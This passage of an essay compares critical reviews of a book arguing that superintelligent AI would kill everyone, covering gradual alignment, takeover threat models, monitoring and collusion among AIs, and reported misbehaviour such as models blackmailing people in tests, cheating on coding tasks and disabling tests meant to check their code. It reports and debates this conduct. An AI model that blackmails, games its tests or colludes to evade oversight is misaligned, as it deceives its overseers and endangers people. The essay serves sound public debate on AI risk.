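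MacAskill also accused the book of relying on a discontinuity. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether humans could align a strong superintelligence by themselves. In his view, they would first have to align or control an AI somewhat below human level, then use its help with the next one, and so on. Defenders of the book told him, as Harms told Collier, that present work is relevant but insufficient. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that the work would be insufficient when it would include whatever those AIs contributed.

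Bensinger doubts that AIs too weak to be dangerous would contribute much to alignment. He expects them to be stumped by the problem or confidently wrong about it, as humans are. He compares gradualists to a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. But this has the same weakness as the dragon comparison. It shows that a dangerous day will come, but not how much the ruler could learn about his general before then.

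### Whether any one system will be decisive

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett and his co-founders at the AI company Mechanize go further than Collier and doubt that there will be a clear dividing line at all (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They point out that there is a wide range between being powerless and being able to take over the world. Microsoft falls within it, since nobody could easily shut it down and it couldn't wipe out humanity. Barnett and his co-founders expect AIs to pass through the same range, where people can see problems and correct them. OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and patching what went wrong.

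Some alignment researchers have come to a similar view. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic says developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Garriga-Alonso argues in the same article that people can fail at alignment many times and recover, because new models need too much capital for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage.

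That is a good argument against a lone AI suddenly overpowering everyone, but Carlsmith had already considered the case where no AI does that. People might need a superintelligent AI to defend them against a superintelligent hacker, and another to supervise an assistant they can't understand. Together these systems might be able to take over, even though none could alone. Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep any one AI from becoming that powerful, and that it would be harder to keep a group of AIs from becoming that powerful together. The GPT models are also limited evidence because none of them was able to stop OpenAI from patching it.

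### How fast gradual progress might be

Some gradualists expect fast progress. MacAskill expects AI to speed up AI research massively, and his best guess is that once AI does all of the research, three to five years of progress will happen in one year. He gives a much larger intelligence explosion a 10 to 20 percent chance.

In 2018 Christiano, who did much to popularise the idea that AI will advance continuously, put the chance of a sudden takeoff at 30 percent. Bensinger recalls that Christiano said in 2022 he might raise this to 50 percent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and that Christiano then lost the bet. Bensinger says these numbers are only guesses, but they are a good reason not to rely on progress staying gradual.

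Even without a sudden jump, an acceleration like the one MacAskill expects would make the gradualists' plan harder to carry out. If AI speeds up alignment research as much as everything else, researchers might still learn what they need to between one generation of AI and the next. But governments would have less time to act on the findings, since at three times the pace, three years of progress would take one year.

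## Which of her other objections recurred among researchers and in the press

Collier's other complaints were more widely shared than her objection about sudden jumps in capability. Other reviewers thought that the book is more certain than its arguments justify, that Yudkowsky and Soares have learned too little from modern AI, or that the writing weakens the book. There is little sign that they took these criticisms from her. Kraus, Barnett and his co-founders, and the reviewers for Transformer and the newsletter Changing Lanes never mention her.

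### "Might" and "will"

In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier said she would agree with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. She thinks there is a strong argument that gradual progress might save us, not that it will, and that a book claiming certainty has to rebut that argument. Harms partly agrees. He and some of his colleagues at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky, and he thinks critics can dispute Yudkowsky's confidence while still telling the world that the risk is unacceptable.

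Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, takes a similar position in a paywalled review that Mowshowitz quotes in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Marcus accepts that nobody has solved alignment, that solving it is really hard, and that governments should be more concerned. But he doesn't accept that any AI smarter than humans will inevitably try to eliminate them, or that humans would inevitably lose. He argues partly that existing AIs have shown no malice, but this misses the point because Yudkowsky and Soares expect indifference. Mowshowitz adds that even if Marcus is right that humans wouldn't inevitably lose, Marcus still grants the AI a large chance of winning, and that this is reason enough not to build it.

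Kraus, who reviewed the book for Lawfare, calls its thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what happens before anyone builds one. He is wary of the book's analogies with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nuclear weapons, unlike a superintelligence, can't copy or improve themselves. Kraus answers that the precursors of nuclear weapons were lethal explosives, while those of superintelligence have so far been mostly harmless chat assistants.

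He also thinks the book makes Sable's takeover too easy. Galvanic does no real safety testing on a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis, and intelligence agencies that detect its cyberattacks blame human hackers. In reality, cheap and fast language models could read a more powerful AI's memories and emails for signs of plotting. Billions of people, and perhaps billions of other AI agents, might also resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, and that the agents could collude with one another instead. Kraus thinks alignment might not need to be perfect to prevent such collusion. He is equally unconvinced by confident sceptics, and says that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

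MacAskill gives a range for the risk of AI takeover, "e.g. 1%-40%", in his response to Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the same discussion, Bensinger told Shlegeris that MIRI cares far more about agreement on points such as whether governments should monitor computing power than about the exact level of risk. Shlegeris agreed that these weaker claims matter most for decisions, but said the book emphasised a much stronger claim, which he thinks it fails to justify. If both are right about the weaker claims, the book most likely needed the stronger one to support its call for a global halt to AI development. MacAskill is happy for governments to be able to monitor chips and slow AI down, but he sees no case that only a global moratorium would make a difference.

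Arnold thinks many of these critics don't really disagree with the book's title. In *The title is reasonable*, he stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about superintelligence built with something like present techniques and understanding. Someone who expects our understanding to improve dramatically first can accept that claim. Arnold also quotes their explanation that the title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is raising a vial of poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend.

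The condition about present understanding makes the title easier to defend but weakens it as an argument for a halt, because nobody knows how much people will understand by the time they can build a superintelligence. The comparison with poison assumes that the person shouting already knows what is in the vial, and Collier complains that the book doesn't establish this.

### A chain of premises

Some critics argued that the book is overconfident because its argument requires too many things to be true at once. Marcus made this point about the story of Sable, an AI that builds biological weapons, blackmails people and escapes detection. He considers each of these improbable. Mowshowitz answered that Sable doesn't need every step to work, because it tries several plans at once and keeps others in reserve.

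That is a good defence of the story, but it doesn't support the argument's premises. Changing Lanes lists five, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow: an AI develops preferences, these conflict with human values, it tries to eliminate humanity, it succeeds, and people can't learn to manage the threat by trial and error.

The reviewer thought the weakest premise was that a capable AI must come to want things. The book gives this about 2,500 words and uses a robotaxi as its example. An AI trained on one set of directions would be useless in another city, so its makers train it to build a model of the streets and find its own way. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such an AI behaves as though it wants to arrive. The reviewer replied that it finds a way round a closed road for the same reason a chess program defends its queen, and that neither needs to want anything.

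This dispute is partly about the word "wants". As Kraus explains, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chess engine "wants" to win only in the sense that it reliably acts that way, and it beats people whether or not it has feelings about winning. But the reviewer also asked why a general problem-solver would have lasting goals and protect them from change, and the robotaxi example doesn't explain this.

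When Changing Lanes reposted the review in 2026, the reviewer qualified this objection because of a new report from Anthropic. Researchers had asked models to grade transcripts. When they said that a negative grade would get the transcript's author punished, the models gave positive grades about 74 percent of the time. When they said that a positive grade would lead to punishment, the figure for the same transcripts fell to 3 percent. The reviewer concluded that the models were guided by the consequences they anticipated, which is "not yet a goal" but a gesture towards one. The preference the experiment found was, if anything, a kind one, and the experiment doesn't show that the models would resist having their preferences changed.

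### Old arguments and new machines

Collier found it suspicious that Yudkowsky and Soares had reached the same conclusions about deep learning as about the hand-written AI they once expected. MacAskill also thought they should have changed their minds more, given how machine learning has developed.

Barnett and his co-founders made the charge most forcefully. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares neither anticipated language models nor predicted that AI this capable would be so easy to make friendly, and that they have always declared new evidence compatible with their theory. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and his co-founders compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. They say this is logically possible, but nobody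 should believe it without specific evidence. They call the approach closer to theology than to science.

They also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts all of a network's weights directly, which they think makes it more like human learning. A child raised in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will, fairly predictably, think so too.

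But direct control over the weights doesn't guarantee the intended result. Stephen McAleese describes a counterexample in *IABIED Book Review*. In 2022 researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game called CoinRun, always putting the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it. Training had rewarded collecting the coin and reaching the end equally, and the AI had learned the wrong goal. More varied training would probably have fixed this, but only because the researchers could see what had gone wrong.

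Defenders of the book reply that Yudkowsky did change his reasons, even though his conclusion stayed the same. According to one reader on LessWrong, the older difficulty was keeping an AI's goals stable as it learns to think better, which careful design might have solved. Deep learning added the difficulty of getting the intended goals into the AI at all, which made Yudkowsky more pessimistic. Harms similarly says that Yudkowsky used to worry about a near miss, such as an AI that cares about love and happiness but not about music and freedom, and now considers the technology too crude to get even that close.

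This answers Collier's suggestion that nothing in the core of the story has changed, but not her complaint that the book should have explained what had changed. Barnett and his co-founders can also still fairly ask what development in AI would have made Yudkowsky *less* worried. But they overstate their case when they call the theory unfalsifiable and then argue that the behaviour of current models is evidence against it, since evidence can't contradict an untestable theory.

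### What misbehaving chatbots show

The evidence they mean is listed in the book's online material. It includes Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people in tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots driving users into delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is what one would expect if AIs have alien drives. Barnett and his co-founders reply, much as Collier did about Sydney, that all of this behaviour is distinctly human. They add that it is rare.

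Harms doubts that anyone knows what Sydney's motives were, or whether it makes sense to say it had any. A reader of the essay by Barnett and his co-founders replied, more usefully, that this may not matter. A human with superhuman intelligence and ordinary selfishness would also be very dangerous, so an AI's preferences don't have to be alien to cause a disaster. This weakens Collier's argument from familiar motives, because a superintelligence with a motive as familiar as jealousy could still be dangerous.

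Several other reviewers wanted more evidence from real systems. Transformer's reviewer thought that research had begun to confirm many of the book's concerns and that Yudkowsky and Soares should have used much more of it. McAleese regretted that they leave out examples like CoinRun. *Review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks for cases in which this kind of misalignment has already happened. Collier had complained that the book uses such evidence only when it helps the argument, whereas these reviewers thought it had left out evidence that would have helped.

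Harms also rejected Collier's remark that solutions exist today, denying that anyone had solved alignment for current models. He offered to bet on what a survey of alignment researchers would find. Collier had claimed only that developers could prevent open hostility like Sydney's reasonably well. Harms replied that hostility is not the only sign of trouble and mentioned models that quietly disable the tests meant to check their code. Both can be right, because developers can fix one obvious fault without knowing how to prevent others.

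Barnett and his co-founders find everyday use more reassuring. Millions of people talk to AIs every day in situations the training data never covered, and developers keep giving these AIs new tools, yet people rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares point to jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, which can make it behave very strangely. They treat this behavior as a hint of how a smarter AI would act in a new environment. Barnett and his co-founders see no reason to expect that a superintelligence in a new environment would face inputs chosen to make it fail.

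They may be right about jailbreaks, but everyday use can't settle the matter. One reader replied that the dangerous behaviour may not appear, or may be trivial to counter, until AIs are very capable. If so, years of pleasant conversation with weaker AIs would look the same whether or not the danger was real.

### The price of a halt

Collier wrote that mainstream safety organisations think MIRI's chip policy would "tank the global economy", and Harms replied that people would lose only future gains. He accepts that share prices would fall for Nvidia and probably other technology companies, but says these prices reflect gains that investors expect but haven't received. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a stock market crash can hurt people who never expected anything from AI. Still, Collier didn't explain how a limit on chips would cause a general economic collapse.

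MacAskill thinks a worldwide halt is extremely unlikely, and that a badly designed one could do harm by letting slower companies catch up, so more would be racing if development resumed before anyone had solved alignment. He also thinks the proposal distracts from technical and political measures that people could take now. He would prefer to pursue many of these at once, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion.

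As an example of the distraction, MacAskill describes trying to persuade someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety to start funding it. This person took the risk of AI takeover very seriously but thought that "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, considered that a dumb idea, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guesses that an article Yudkowsky had written for *Time* was largely responsible. This is only one conversation, and MacAskill is agnostic about whether the authors' message does more good than harm.

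The obvious reply is that small measures are worth choosing only if they work. One reader asked MacAskill how his measures would together delay superintelligence by decades or produce one that doesn't kill everyone. Mowshowitz doesn't endorse the halt, but he thinks people who believe that nothing less would help should say so. The disagreement therefore depends on how likely the smaller measures are to succeed. The book would have to settle that question before its proposal could look like the only option.

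Transformer's reviewer found the policy understandable given what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but thought they didn't explain why governments should choose these particular measures or why other proposals would fail. The reviewer also thought that they had described the policy in the most shocking way possible, and that they didn't need to dwell on bombing datacenters because every international agreement carries an implicit threat of force.

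### Examples and prose

Collier said that the book is full of examples that don't quite make sense, and she argued longest about the alchemists. Harms thought that by "alchemists" Yudkowsky and Soares meant people who knew specific processes but not the general principles, and became overconfident as a result. Collier replied that alchemists were often the same people as the natural scientists of their day, including Isaac Newton and Tycho Brahe, and that as far as she knew they were no more arrogant than their contemporaries. She is probably right about the history, but the case for or against superintelligence doesn't depend on it.

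Transformer's reviewer called the book "a chore to read" and its prose smug. The book spends five pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl but doesn't adequately explain technical terms that newcomers need. The reviewer also asked why humans keep monkeys around if a superintelligence would exterminate us. A reader replied that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species.

The Changing Lanes reviewer objected to the book's jokes, such as calling nuclear holocaust "a bad day", and thought they would put off the politicians and officials whom Yudkowsky and Soares most need to persuade. Barnett and his co-founders disliked the parables. In the chapter on misalignment, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 about a fictional AI called Mink, and found almost no research.

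Readers disagree so much about the quality of the writing that it is hard to draw any conclusion from their opinions. According to Mowshowitz, Piper thought the first half was weak and the second stronger, while the journalist Timothy Lee, who doubts the central argument, found the book surprisingly well written and liked the first few chapters best. Complaints that the book is unclear are more useful when they identify a missing step in the argument, as Collier's usually do.

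### What the press added

McAleese is unfair to some journalists in complaining that many of their reviews cover the arguments only lightly and criticise the style or the authors instead. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects to the book's "unexamined premises", as Collier did. It also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence, which is a different objection from hers.

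| Collier's objection | Reviewers who raised something similar | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| The book doesn't prove its certain conclusion | Marcus, Kraus, MacAskill, Shlegeris, Changing Lanes, Reason | Arnold, Mowshowitz |
| Its authors haven't updated enough | MacAskill, Barnett and colleagues | Harms, Mowshowitz |
| Misbehaviour by current AI isn't alien | Barnett and colleagues | Harms |
| The halt is impractical or too costly | MacAskill | Harms, Mowshowitz |
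| Examples or explanations are unclear | Transformer, Changing Lanes | Harms, on the alchemists |

Some reviewers also wrote about Yudkowsky himself. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) calls the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi, low-grade tech analysis and bad geopolitical assessment". It also says that his Harry Potter fan fiction inspired Caroline Ellison, who ran Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and the leader of a group accused of links to several killings. These connections have no bearing on whether a superintelligence would kill people.

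Transformer makes a better point using Yudkowsky's biography, presenting him as a tragic figure whose warnings helped start the race he feared. He introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major backer, and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was an avid reader of his work. Collier mentions his influence on safety researchers but not these links to DeepMind and OpenAI. This history is a reason to be careful about assuming that a vivid warning will make people stop, though it isn't evidence against his argument.

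Another complaint was that the book distracts from other dangers. The Changing Lanes reviewer feared that concentrating on superintelligence would make people neglect less catastrophic but far more probable problems. Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and sits on a trust that helps govern Anthropic, also warned that the book could make people overlook other serious risks. Mowshowitz saw no conflict between worrying about extinction and worrying about anything else. Collier doesn't make this complaint, and the work she wants to protect is mostly research on preventing an AI takeover.

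The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", and lists this with other failed prophecies, including Malthus's about population and those about the Y2K computer bug. Collier's example of a failed prediction, about the village idiot and Einstein, is more relevant because it concerns how AI develops. Still, the Guardian's reviewer doesn't dismiss Yudkowsky for his failed predictions, and remarks that a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial doom-monger "and still be right".
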